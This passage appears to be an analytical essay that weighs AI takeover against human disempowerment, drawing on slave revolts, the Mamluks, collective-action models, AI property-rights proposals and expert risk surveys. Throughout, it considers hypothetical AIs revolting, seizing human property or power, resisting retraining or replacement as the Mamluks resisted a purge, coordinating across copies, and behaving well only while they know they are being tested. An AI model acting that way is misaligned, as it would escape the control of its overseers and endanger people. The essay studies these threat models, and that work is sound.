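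A defeated revolt can still change policy. Britain crushed a huge slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32, then passed a law in 1833 abolishing slavery in most of its empire. Many historians think the revolt helped persuade Parliament.

Large revolts were possible only under unusual conditions. A review of Genovese's book in The New York Review of Books lists several, including conflict within the ruling class, famine or economic distress, and a society that left room for independent black leaders. These conditions were less favourable in the United States, so large revolts were much less likely there than in Jamaica, Brazil or Saint-Domingue. Hodkinson mentions that Cartledge used Genovese's work to explain why Messenian helots could revolt when slaves elsewhere in Greece could not. The Messenians were one people living in their own country, while the captives in an Athenian silver mine might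 come from a dozen places and share no language.

As in the conquests of Mexico and India, numbers alone had little effect on the outcome. In Sparta and Saint-Domingue, the rulers fell after an outside enemy or infighting had weakened them, and foreign pressure helped weaken the rulers of South Africa. Humans are divided among rival states and companies, so AIs would soon have a conflict among humans to exploit.

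The low success rate also comes mostly from uprisings by unarmed workers against rulers who could call in an army, so it is much weaker evidence about workers who serve as the army. If AIs flew the drones and ran the communications, they would start from a position closer to that of the Mamluks.

Forced labour usually ended for reasons other than revolt. Erdil told Patel that slavery disappeared mainly because the Industrial Revolution made it inefficient, and noted that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel gave more credit to the British abolitionists and the empire that took up their cause. He also cited a historian who linked the scale of Roman slavery, perhaps 20% of the people under Roman rule, to the maturity of the Roman economy, so economic development does not always reduce slavery.

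Their disagreement hardly affects the premise, because in both accounts the people who ended slavery were mostly not slaves. Neither cause would obviously free AIs. An owner has no economic reason to give up workers that cost little and don't need guarding.

### Why each rebel would rather stay at home

Economists have explained why so few of the oppressed revolt by pointing to each person's weak incentive to join. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that a large group often fails to pursue an interest all its members share, because each can leave the effort to others. Tullock applied this to political violence in *The paradox of revolution* (1971). As Econlib summarises him, one person's decision to join hardly changes a revolution's chance of success, so the benefits of success give that person almost no reason to join.

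Suppose freedom would be worth $100,000 to each of a million workers. Joining a revolt costs a worker $1,000, mostly in risk of punishment, and raises the chance of victory by one in a million, so the worker's average gain from joining is only 10 cents. Because of this free-rider problem, everyone stays home, even though victory would be worth $100 billion to them as a group.

Tullock concluded that dictators have much more to fear from the people around them than from the public. A general who turns against the ruler can make a real difference to the outcome and may become a minister. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) finds that much of this is correct, but that mass revolts can occur when joining takes little effort or risk and people get satisfaction from taking part. People then join once they expect enough others to join.

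Mark Granovetter's threshold models, on which Apolte builds, show how fragile this is. In a group of 100 workers, one might be willing to rebel alone, another once there is one rebel, another once there are two, and so on, until all 100 have joined. If the second worker instead waits for two rebels, the revolt stops at one person, although the workers are almost exactly as angry as before. Apolte concludes that we can't infer the likelihood of a revolution from how badly a government treats its people.

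Copies of one AI would probably have nearly the same threshold for joining a revolt. If every copy waited for a thousand others, none would start. But if some event led them all to expect a thousand rebels, they would all join at once. A long period without trouble would therefore be poor evidence of safety.

Rebels can also force one another to take part. Rouanet (2024) argues that revolutionaries can overcome free-riding by punishing whoever contributes least, and interprets the Terror of the French Revolution partly as an example of this.

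### When revolt pays the group

If the workers could act as one, they would still have to decide whether revolt was worth it. The best-known answer comes from Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, derives a simple version. Let the elite receive a share *θ* of all income, and let a revolt destroy a fraction *μ* of the economy. Revolt always succeeds, and afterwards the workers take everything that is left. They go from 1 − *θ* to 1 − *μ*, so they gain if

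*θ* > *μ*

If the elite takes half of a total income of 100 and a revolt would destroy a fifth of the economy, a revolt would raise the workers' income from 50 to 80. To prevent this, the elite has to hand over 30 of its 50, which leaves it with 20, since it can never keep more than a revolt would destroy.

But the workers may not trust the elite to keep paying, because the elite can cancel the payments once the crowds go home. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that several European elites gave poor people the vote for this reason, so that the poor could defend the payments themselves. If the poor can threaten revolt at almost any time, however, the elite never gets a safe chance to break its promise, and payments may be enough without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's example is Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of its day and an early welfare state. AIs that could always revolt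 might similarly trust people's concessions, although people would have no such reason to trust concessions from the AIs.

How much people lose by revolting also changes over time. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models unrest as more likely during a recession, because the poor then have less income to lose by disrupting the economy.

Apolte mainly objects that *θ* > *μ* shows only that the group as a whole would gain. Acemoglu and Robinson remove the free-rider problem by assuming that rebels can exclude everyone else from the spoils. Rebels might be able to keep confiscated farms for themselves, but they can't stop others from benefiting when a dictatorship ends. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Inequality and Regime Change*, also doubt that inequality has the simple effect these models predict, because it gives the rich more to defend as well as giving the poor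 more reason to demand change.

### One inequality, two opposite conclusions

When victory is certain, the attack inequality from earlier reduces to Acemoglu and Robinson's condition. The same formula therefore underlies both the claim that AIs would gain little by attacking, which requires the human share to be small, and the claim that subject majorities overthrow their rulers, which requires it to be large.

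The table shows how much richer or poorer AIs would be as a group after a successful revolt.

| Human share of income | Revolt destroys 2% | Revolt destroys 10% | Revolt destroys 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1% | −9% | −29% |
| 5% | +3% | −5% | −26% |
| 10% | +9% | 0% | −22% |
| 20% | +23% | +13% | −13% |
| 50% | +96% | +80% | +40% |

The historical minorities belong at the bottom of the table. Spartans took perhaps half of the Messenian harvest, and white South Africans received more than half of all income. At that level, the majority would gain from a revolt even if it destroyed nearly half of the economy. Erdil's late economy, in which AIs already receive almost everything, belongs in the top row. If a revolt would destroy 10% of the economy, a human share above 10% supports the comparison with uprisings, and a smaller share supports the low-payoff argument.

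Which row applies depends largely on whether AIs can own anything. Suppose AIs produce 100 units of output, and electricity, chips and repairs take 20. If people own the AIs, people collect the other 80, and the economy resembles a plantation. A revolt that destroyed 10 would leave the AIs with 90 instead of 20. If AIs earned wages and kept most of them, the human share could fall to a few per cent, and AIs would have little material reason to revolt. The low-payoff argument therefore assumes that people have already given up most of the income from AIs' labour, the kind of income the Spartans and the planters fought to keep.

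Measuring the human share per individual changes how large it looks, but not whether the AIs would gain by revolting. With a trillion AIs and 8 billion people, a human share of 1% gives each person about 1.3 times as much as each AI, while a share of 30% gives each person more than 50 times as much. An AI that cared about equal treatment might object strongly to 30% and hardly at all to 1%.

Someone could keep both arguments by applying them to different periods, using the comparison with uprisings for the years before the human share has fallen. AIs would then have to become strong enough to win while that share was still large. That could easily happen, because one new model can change what AIs are capable of, while ownership usually changes through years of sales, inheritance and legislation.

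The other way to reconcile them is to drop the claim that AIs would take the surplus. AIs might leave people their 1% and take only the power to shut AIs down, retrain them or decide what they build. People would then lose control but keep their income and their lives, as the larger argument predicts. But this version assumes that AIs want safety or freedom of action. Uprisings by workers whose rulers took their crops are weak evidence for that. Only the Mamluks, who killed a ruler because he threatened to remove them, are much of a parallel.

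### Whether AIs would have a grievance

Slaves wanted freedom before anyone enslaved them, and their masters could punish them for wanting it but could not make them stop. They also had reasons to hate their position that no AI shares, because an AI has no human body to injure and no family to lose. Hodkinson cites estimates that forced separation broke up about a third of slaves' first marriages in the upper part of the American South. Erdil told Patel that work on colonial sugar plantations was so harsh that owners probably could not have paid people to do it, which is why they used force.

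Developers also have some choice over what an AI wants. An AI that likes being useful may have no more wish to escape its work than a sheepdog has to stop herding. This seems to set AIs apart from the helots, who had human desires and, for the most part, could not have been trained to be content with losing half of every harvest.

An AI without a grievance could still be dangerous, however, because an unintended goal could give it a reason to remove people. The Mamluks revolted because they expected a purge, even though they had land revenue, high rank and a famous victory. An AI due for replacement or retraining could have a similar reason to revolt.

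The Mamluks also show how training for loyalty can go wrong. By all accounts they served al-Salih well, but they killed his son within months of al-Salih's death. Years of training had perhaps made them loyal to the man who bought and rewarded them, and to one another, but not to whoever inherited the throne. A developer could likewise test whether an AI obeys its present operators and wrongly assume that it would obey their successors.

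Owners of AIs can test and retrain them in ways no slaveholder could. Thucydides says the Spartans invited the helots to choose those who had fought best for Sparta, promising to free them. The Spartans reasoned that the men boldest in claiming freedom would be the most likely to rebel, and about 2,000 of those chosen disappeared. Some historians doubt this story, and the test it describes would have been crude and unlikely to work twice. A company can place copies of an AI in a thousand invented situations, read what they write to one another, and retrain the model if some of them plot. The copies don't remember earlier tests unless someone lets them. The method fails if the AI recognises a test and behaves well until it is over.

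But copying could also remove the free-rider problem, the main reason oppressed majorities don't rebel. A human rebel risks his own life for a benefit that goes mostly to others. An AI that cared only about a goal it shared with its copies would count the whole benefit as its own. In the earlier example, raising the chance of a $100 billion victory by one in a million would be worth $100,000 to such an AI, far more than the $1,000 it costs to join. This depends on copies sharing goals as well as ancestry, and the experiments on cooperation between copies don't establish whether they do.

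### What became of the old rulers

Of the four cases, only Saint-Domingue ended in a mass killing of the former ruling group. This came after France had tried to restore slavery, and Dessalines justified it partly by citing the danger that the French would return. In South Africa and Egypt, the former rulers lost power but mostly survived. The Spartans went on ruling a smaller territory. If AIs behaved like these rebels, humans would be more likely to lose power than to be exterminated, as the larger argument claims.

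Part of the reason is that the winners often needed the losers. Louverture invited white planters back to run their estates and made former slaves work on them for a share of the crop, because he needed exports to pay for his army. The ANC needed white engineers, investors and tax officials. Dessalines spared doctors even while ordering massacres. The Messenians, by contrast, had run their farms largely without their masters, and once free they had no use for the Spartans. AIs that already did nearly all the work would have as little use for humans.

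The Mamluks defended Egypt against the Mongols and made Cairo rich. *al-Mamluk Takeover* describes their rise to power as an improvement for civilisation and quotes the historian Ibn Khaldun, who saw their arrival as a gift from God. Their record is less reassuring about AIs, because the Mamluks had needs that AIs would not share. They ate bread, prayed in mosques and lived on taxes from farmland, so they could not prosper for long if the farmers starved.

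The defeated rulers also had somewhere to go or someone to protect them. Spartans could withdraw behind their own borders, and planters could sail to Cuba or Louisiana. Humans who lost to AIs everywhere at once would have no other country to flee to. The massacre in Haiti still left nearly 30 million people alive in France, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often a revolt would end in extinction.

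## Whether law and property would protect a human minority

In several of the historical cases, the winners spared their former rulers partly because they still needed them. People who no longer worked would need some other protection, most obviously the law. Courts already protect many people who produce nothing, including infants, heirs and the retired. If AIs did all the work, people could live on rents, dividends and state payments for as long as the AIs kept today's laws.

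Patel thinks that humanity's entire stake in the future depends on whether law and property survive. Shares in a stock market that has grown a thousandfold are worth something only if AIs honour them, so AIs need their own reasons to maintain the legal system. He finds it encouraging that institutions have adapted to great change before. The US government still governs Apple, though nobody who wrote American laws in 1780 imagined such a company.

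### Taxpayers and pensioners

Patel compares humans living among AIs to pensioners living among taxpayers. In the United States, he says, roughly 20% of a six-figure income goes to old people. Few workers would choose to give a fifth of their pay to a 70-year-old stranger, and fewer still to a millionaire retiree in Illinois, but they pay the tax because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse. They might leave if the rate were 99% or if the law barred them from working, and Patel thinks people shouldn't put AIs in that position. He warns that if people treat AIs as they treat factory-farmed animals, they risk a slave revolt and would deserve it.

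He also points out that people start with a lot of leverage, because they own the computers, the factories and the power contracts. AIs that built their own civilisation in the desert would grow more slowly than AIs that rented what they needed from humans. This is a good reason to expect AIs to cooperate at first, but it no longer applies once they own enough factories to build everything else they need.

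Family ties protect pensioners, as does younger people's expectation of growing old themselves. People living among AIs would have neither protection. Pensioners also vote, and the state that collects taxes for their pensions has police who don't answer only to taxpayers. People would therefore depend on keeping control of the state after losing their economic role, which few groups have done for long.

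### The fear of being next

Self-interest might protect humans even if kinship can't. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues, like Barnett, that AIs with property would leave human property alone because each would fear losing its own next. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company founded by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil that sells training environments to AI developers, so his argument doesn't independently confirm theirs.

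Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Seizing the property would bring every other American about $3,000. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main obstacle is that people would expect more seizures. People in Wyoming would wonder whether they were next. Owners everywhere would invest less, and there would be less to buy. Americans own well over $100 trillion, so if the seizure lowered the value of everything else by even 1%, they would lose all they had gained.

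Assadi cites Russia between 1918 and 1921 as evidence of what happens when property becomes insecure. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned grain and banned private trade. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. The civil war at the time accounts for some of the damage. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the farms and factories, so the collapse is good evidence that robbing producers ruins an economy, but weaker evidence about the effects of robbing people who produce nothing.

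Filan pressed Assadi on this difference with a hypothetical in which three grades of AI, from A (the weakest) to C (the strongest), all work while humans don't. The AIs could agree to dispossess whoever does nothing useful, and the A-grade AIs would be safe because they still have jobs. Assadi replied that such a rule is bad for anyone who expects to stop working, and that better AIs will eventually make the A-grade ones useless too. They will then be living on their savings, like the humans, in a society that has decided it can liquidate the useless.

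This explains how taking humans' small share could do lasting harm to AIs, a step the low-payoff argument was missing. The explanation is stronger if more AIs see themselves in the humans' position.

### How repeated trade changes the incentives

*AI Rights for Human Safety* defends AI property on different grounds. Salib and Goldstein start from a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and AIs each do better by attacking. The two sides can't escape it by signing a treaty, because if one destroyed the other, nobody on the losing side would be left to sue. Giving AIs a right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either. People would bear the whole burden of such a right, so AIs would expect them to withdraw it as soon as it became inconvenient.

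Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. Suppose a buyer and a seller would each gain 3 from an honest sale. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. Each side has a reason to cheat, so they don't trade, and each gets 1. If a court can make a cheat pay damages, the cheat gets only 2, and both sides prefer to deal honestly. An AI with the right to sue could sell a vaccine for computing time, then sell another, and no single sale would be too large for a court to enforce.

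A gain of 3 looks trivial beside the 5,000 that an attacker can get from an undefended opponent. But an attack happens once, while trade can go on. After 1,667 honest sales, each side has earned 5,001. If both sides expect to trade for longer than that, the choice looks like this, with the payoff to AIs first:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
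| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

With contract rights, an AI does better by trading if it expects people to trade, but it still does better by attacking if it expects an attack, since it gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of nothing. Peace is therefore possible but not certain, because each side still has to believe that the other wants it.

The sum also depends on how much the parties discount future sales. If each sale is worth less than 99.94% of the one before, the total never reaches 5,000, however long trading lasts. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would merely require more sales, but that is true only if the discount is smaller than this. Parties that trade every day can discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace. If they trade once a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year.

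More seriously, the model assumes that an attack ends all trade. AIs that defeated humanity could keep trading with one another and would lose only their earnings from trade with humans. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In the Indian cities, however, each community had something to sell that the other wanted.

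Whether people would have anything to sell depends on what AIs are short of. Like Thompson in his zinc example, Salib and Goldstein think an AI short of chips might hire people to look after its servers, since people don't need chips to live and their work would free its chips for more valuable tasks. If the AI were short of energy, people would be using up what it needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

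They concede that these rights would not protect people once they had nothing to offer. People who live entirely on what AIs produce would be in that position, so this argument covers only the years before full automation. Assadi's argument is meant to work after that, because it depends on AIs valuing secure property rather than human work.

### What happened to the landowners

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that owning property would be enough to protect humans. Like Duvenaud, he points to the landed aristocracy, which had the capital to pay for the new factories and railways and should have come out ahead. Instead, it lost most or all of its influence within a century or two, through revolution in some countries but peacefully in many others.

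Millidge gives several reasons, and most of them would apply to people who owned shares when AIs took over the work:

- The most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and people who understood the old kind often missed the new.
- Nobody could invest in everything. New companies produced much of the growth, and outsiders found it hard to buy into them early.
- Landlords couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on a given site, so they charged too little rent and the industrialists kept the difference.
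- The managers of a business know far more about it than its shareholders do, so owners often have little control over what they own.

Small losses in people's share of wealth add up when growth is fast. If people owned everything at first but received only half of the growth that their share of the capital entitled them to, they would own three-quarters of everything after the economy doubled once and about 6% after it doubled ten times. They would still be nearly 60 times as rich as at the start, because the economy would be about a thousand times as large. Millidge expects this kind of relative disempowerment. He thinks people would probably live much better than they do now for a long time, while their control of the economy shrank quickly.

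Barnett agrees that human influence will probably decline, but he draws a more optimistic lesson from the history of the aristocracy. He says aristocrats were individuals with different interests, and many of them gained personally from industry, some by making fortunes as industrialists. Blocking the factories might have preserved their class's power for a few decades while leaving the country poorer for everyone, including most aristocrats. He thinks people could likewise do well as individuals while humanity's share declined, and he doesn't think a peaceful decline is necessarily bad.

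The aristocrats who prospered are easier to remember than those who didn't. British dukes still own large estates, but Russian nobles lost theirs after 1917. Nobles made up about 2% of Europe's population in the 18th century, and far fewer people live on inherited land now. The survivors could also find new sources of wealth, which humans might be unable to do in a world of AIs. A duke's younger son could become a banker or marry a manufacturer's daughter, but someone whose work is worth nothing can only invest, unless technology lets people upgrade themselves, as Barnett and Assadi both hope.

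One reader of Millidge's essay gave the stronger reply that if people had loyal AIs as capable as any others, those AIs could find the new investments and watch the managers. It would be as if a fixed share of all industrialists had devoted their lives to enriching the aristocracy. Property would then protect people because some AIs were on their side, so the protection would depend on how well developers can align those AIs.

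### Losing property lawfully

Britain's landowners lost ground partly through legislation. Parliament introduced a new estate duty in 1894 and raised it steeply over the following decades. In 1911, Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to block taxes. It did not abolish private property, and the higher taxes on landowners gave factory owners no reason to stop investing.

AIs with political power could do something similar to people. They might tax every landowner the rent that the most profitable user of the land would pay. Suppose a family's flat has room for 200 racks of servers, and AI companies would pay $1,000 a month for the space for each rack. The family would owe $2.4 million a year. AIs that owned land would owe the same tax, but those using it for servers could pay from the servers' earnings.

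The family might still manage if its shares had grown as fast as the value of its land. People who owned only their homes would have to leave, and if the tax applied everywhere, they would have nowhere to go. A tax like this would cause little of the fear that Assadi relies on, because it doesn't break a promise or single anyone out. Idle AIs would also dislike it, since they too would have to pay for space they weren't using profitably, but working AIs might welcome it.

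The rights that Assadi, Salib and Goldstein propose don't include a vote, so AIs couldn't pass such a tax while people still controlled their parliaments. Property law therefore protects people only while they have real influence over who writes it.

### Tasmanians and Cherokees

Assadi considers British Tasmania the most plausible case of a total dispossession that benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had lost many technologies by the time Europeans arrived around 1800. Settlers and Tasmanians killed one another in scattered fights. The government then moved most of the surviving Tasmanians to Flinders Island, where many died. Some Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal women whom seal hunters took to live with them on nearby islands.

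The settlers bought, sold and inherited land among themselves under English law throughout. A farmer near Hobart had no reason to think that the government would take his farm because it had taken the Tasmanians' land, since everyone could tell which group was protected. AIs could distinguish just as clearly between themselves and humans, and protect only their own property.

Assadi answered that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a legal system. Filan remarked that the gap between humans and AIs would presumably become that large at some point. Assadi agreed, but expected humans and AIs to have shared one system of property for a long time by then, so his case depends mostly on the second point.

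The Cherokees are a test of whether law and property protect a minority, since they had treaties with the United States. By the 1820s many of them farmed in the American style, and in 1827 they adopted a constitution modelled on the American one. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia gave the land to white settlers by lottery anyway, and the settlers held it under ordinary property law. The army drove most of the Cherokees west in 1838.

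Assadi calls this irrational, because other tribes learned that American promises were worthless and fought harder. He may be right about the country as a whole. But the settlers got farms at once, while the army and later settlers further west fought the resulting wars. A group of AIs that took human property could also keep the gains and leave others to deal with the distrust it caused.

Assadi prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier plan, which he considers economically rational though not necessarily just. Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to take up modern farming. Assadi roughly estimates that they would then have needed only a tenth of their land, and the government could have pressed them to sell the rest. If AIs followed a similar plan, people might keep a tenth of what they own.

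Most conquests have stopped well short of total dispossession, as Assadi says. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands until 1948. According to one story, the Mongols meant to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. His argument would not protect people who had nothing to tax except their property.

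### What AIs would have to expect

The disagreement can be reduced to two numbers. Let *s* be the human share of all wealth, and suppose that AIs would divide it in proportion to what each already owned. An AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Let *r* be the extra chance that other AIs later take everything it has, because the seizure has shown that they can. The AI gains on average only if

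*r* < *s*

An AI should join in taking humans' property unless the extra risk exceeds the share of everything that humans own. That limit is 1% if humans own 1%, and 30% if they own 30%. Distant risks count for less, so an AI that discounts the future at 3% a year and expects to be safe for 50 years would accept a risk of about 4% to get its part of a 1% share.

Assadi has to assume that most AIs will become obsolete while they still own property, and that they will mind losing it. AIs might avoid obsolescence if they or their owners could keep upgrading them. Assadi asks why people couldn't have upgrades too. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to improve, because engineers can design them for it and have records of how they were trained. An AI that cared only about goals its successor shared would not mind being replaced.

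Even if the strongest AIs never became obsolete, weaker ones might protect people. Filan imagined such an economy, in which the strongest AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages after seeing humans lose everything. Filan answered that the strongest AIs could take the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, a temptation that has no equivalent in Alaska. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy their own computers first. That threat would protect humans only if the weaker AIs treated an attack on humans as an attack on themselves.

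Some evidence comes from people in a similar position. Filan pointed out that people who expect powerful AIs have a reason to set a good example by not killing weaker creatures, yet most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi replied that animals don't respect the rule against killing either, and that few people have thought about being succeeded, whereas AIs will know about it from the start. He added that perhaps he should go back to being a vegetarian. He also invoked Martin Niemöller's poem about the people who came for one group after another, but its speaker confesses that he did not speak out until it was too late.

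People who expect AIs to seize human property have to assume that the AIs could agree to rob humans once and then stop. One-time seizures have precedents. In 1865 American slaveholders lost what the law had counted as billions of dollars' worth of property, almost all without compensation. After the Second World War, Japan's government made landlords sell about a third of the country's farmland for payments that inflation made almost worthless. Both measures were far more just than robbing a harmless minority would be. But in both countries other owners kept investing, because they could see why the state had taken this property and not theirs.

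AIs might find it harder to trust such a limit, since the next useless owners would be some of them. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. A treaty bot could carry out the seizure, divide the proceeds and guarantee that no AI would be next. But it could fail if one party hid a flaw in it, or if weaker parties couldn't inspect it properly. Assadi concedes that if AIs coordinated perfectly, they would not need property rights to keep the peace among themselves.

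Very poor coordination would be dangerous too. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of starting to take human property, and that the others would have less reason to hold back once one had started. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one starts is about 63%. Assadi hopes that the rest would police the offender, as the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land. His argument is strongest if AIs cooperate well enough to punish an AI that takes property, but not well enough to agree on a common victim.

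This protection also depends on AIs arriving gradually. A single AI that quickly outgrew the economy would need no partners and would have nobody to reassure. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, AI software improves explosively if its efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that recent progress has met this condition. He expects worse returns when AIs have to work with a fixed number of chips and generate their own data, and in January 2026 he put the chance of an explosion at 5–10%. A much higher chance would be a reason to trust property less.

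### Whether to give AIs rights

Assadi argues that people should let AIs own property before AIs are strong enough to take it. He would wait until AIs have consistent goals across different situations, and then let them earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and hold property. He puts the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs have these rights and perhaps twice that if they don't.

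Filan wonders whether this is secretly a proposal to pause AI development, since few companies would pay to build a worker that could keep its wages. Assadi answers that companies would have to train AIs that want to pay them back, which would give each company a direct financial reason to solve alignment. At present, a company that builds a dangerous AI takes all the profit and shares the risk with everyone else. Assadi compares this to slavery in Virginia, where someone likened slaveholding to running a tiger farm after Nat Turner's revolt of 1831. A softer version of the plan would give the developer a fixed share of the AI's earnings.

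If companies could train AIs to hand over their wages, they could presumably train them not to kill anyone, and people would have less need of the plan. Assadi replies that the first AIs will probably be easy to align but that their successors' values will drift. He sees property as a second line of defence that people should build while AIs are still aligned.

Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, rejects the idea of granting machines rights or legal personhood. He told AI experts at the Vatican on 30 October that machines are tools, and that giving them this status could obscure human responsibility. People who suffered harm might have to confront "a faceless entity", in the English text reproduced by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) in *Report from the Vatican*.

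His worry is that companies could use an AI's legal personhood to avoid liability. Someone injured by a company's robot can sue the company today. If the robot were a legal person, the company might tell the victim to sue the robot, which might have no money. Companies sometimes use subsidiaries with few assets in the same way. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping developers liable alongside their AIs, or by requiring insurance. Salib and Goldstein would add that an AI with property can at least pay damages, and that courts can't impose duties on something the law treats as an object. Leo XIV also objects that AIs have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. That counts against giving them rights for their own sake, but Salib and Goldstein's case depends only on how AIs behave.

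Rights would also speed up the loss of influence that Millidge describes. AIs that earned wages could invest them, and Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property whatever people do. He thinks people would then have no reason to fight AIs over it. Millidge instead recommends preventing AIs from becoming independent agents that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially, at least until people can upgrade themselves enough to keep up. An AI with savings has more to lose in a war, but it can also peacefully outbid people for land, companies and political favours.

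## How the two outcomes compare in likelihood and in badness

Letting AIs own property might make a war less likely and a slow loss of influence more likely. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how likely each outcome already is and how much worse extinction would be than losing control.

### Surveys that ask about both at once

The best-known survey of AI researchers combined the two outcomes in one question, so its results don't show which one researchers consider more likely. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round in 2024, but papers published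 in 2026 still cite the 2023 figures.

An answer of 5% could mean 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. The word "similarly" makes the answer even harder to interpret, because someone who expected people to live comfortably under AI rule might decide that this was less severe than extinction and leave it out of their estimate.

Even specialists interpret "extinction or permanent disempowerment" differently. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk gave it a median probability of 25% before 2100. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence. A third thought that ceding control would probably end in extinction anyway.

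Kestin and Soares asked the merged question at a Harvard talk about Soares's book, telling the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket in about an hour. Most people didn't change their answer, but newcomers to the subject often did. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so its answers are weak evidence of opinion in general. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models the 2023 question word for word, so the 10% in its title has the same ambiguity.

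Informal estimates are no clearer. People in the industry often quote their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Two people with the same p(doom) may therefore expect different outcomes.

### Studies that separate them

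O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, dislike asking researchers for such probabilities because they think it hides how varied and uncertain their views are. In mid-2024 they instead asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and sorted about 3,700 replies by subject. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of replies, alignment and control in 4.0%, and disempowerment in 1.0%. People may worry most about whatever they think is worst, so these figures don't show that researchers think extinction is likelier than disempowerment. The categories also overlap, as the sample reply for existential risk mentions both a rogue AI taking over and human extinction.

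Other studies measure catastrophe by deaths or damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. But the study's examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which fall far short of extinction and needn't involve loss of control.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a stricter definition of catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within a five-year period. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely this was by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if progress was rapid. Nearly any extinction caused by AI would meet this definition, so these experts presumably consider extinction less likely still.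 In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance by 2100 at 12% for a catastrophe of this size and 3% for extinction. A takeover that killed nobody would not count in either forecast.

The institute came closer to separating the outcomes in April and May 2023, when it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project. Half the participants were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and half were experts worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading and arguing, but hardly changed their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives each group's median forecasts for 2100.

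| Outcome by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction and nobody intends it | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI, or people using it, more than halves the population without causing extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Most of the population survives but well-being is very low, mainly because of AI acting without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
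| Most of the population survives but well-being is very low, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Most of the population survives and well-being is very high | 38% | 13.5% |

The worried group thought extinction more likely than miserable survival, while the sceptics thought the reverse. The worried group gave about 15% to extinction of any kind and 3% to very low well-being, and the sceptics gave about 0.06% and 6.5%, though totals made by adding medians are only approximate. Very low well-being meant a score below 4 out of 10 in the median country, when the actual score was about 5.7. This outcome resembles absolute disempowerment, but people could also be miserable under a human dictator.

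The forecasters also gave the year by which they expected to agree that AI had replaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "Never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that they thought this change was less than 50% likely ever to happen.

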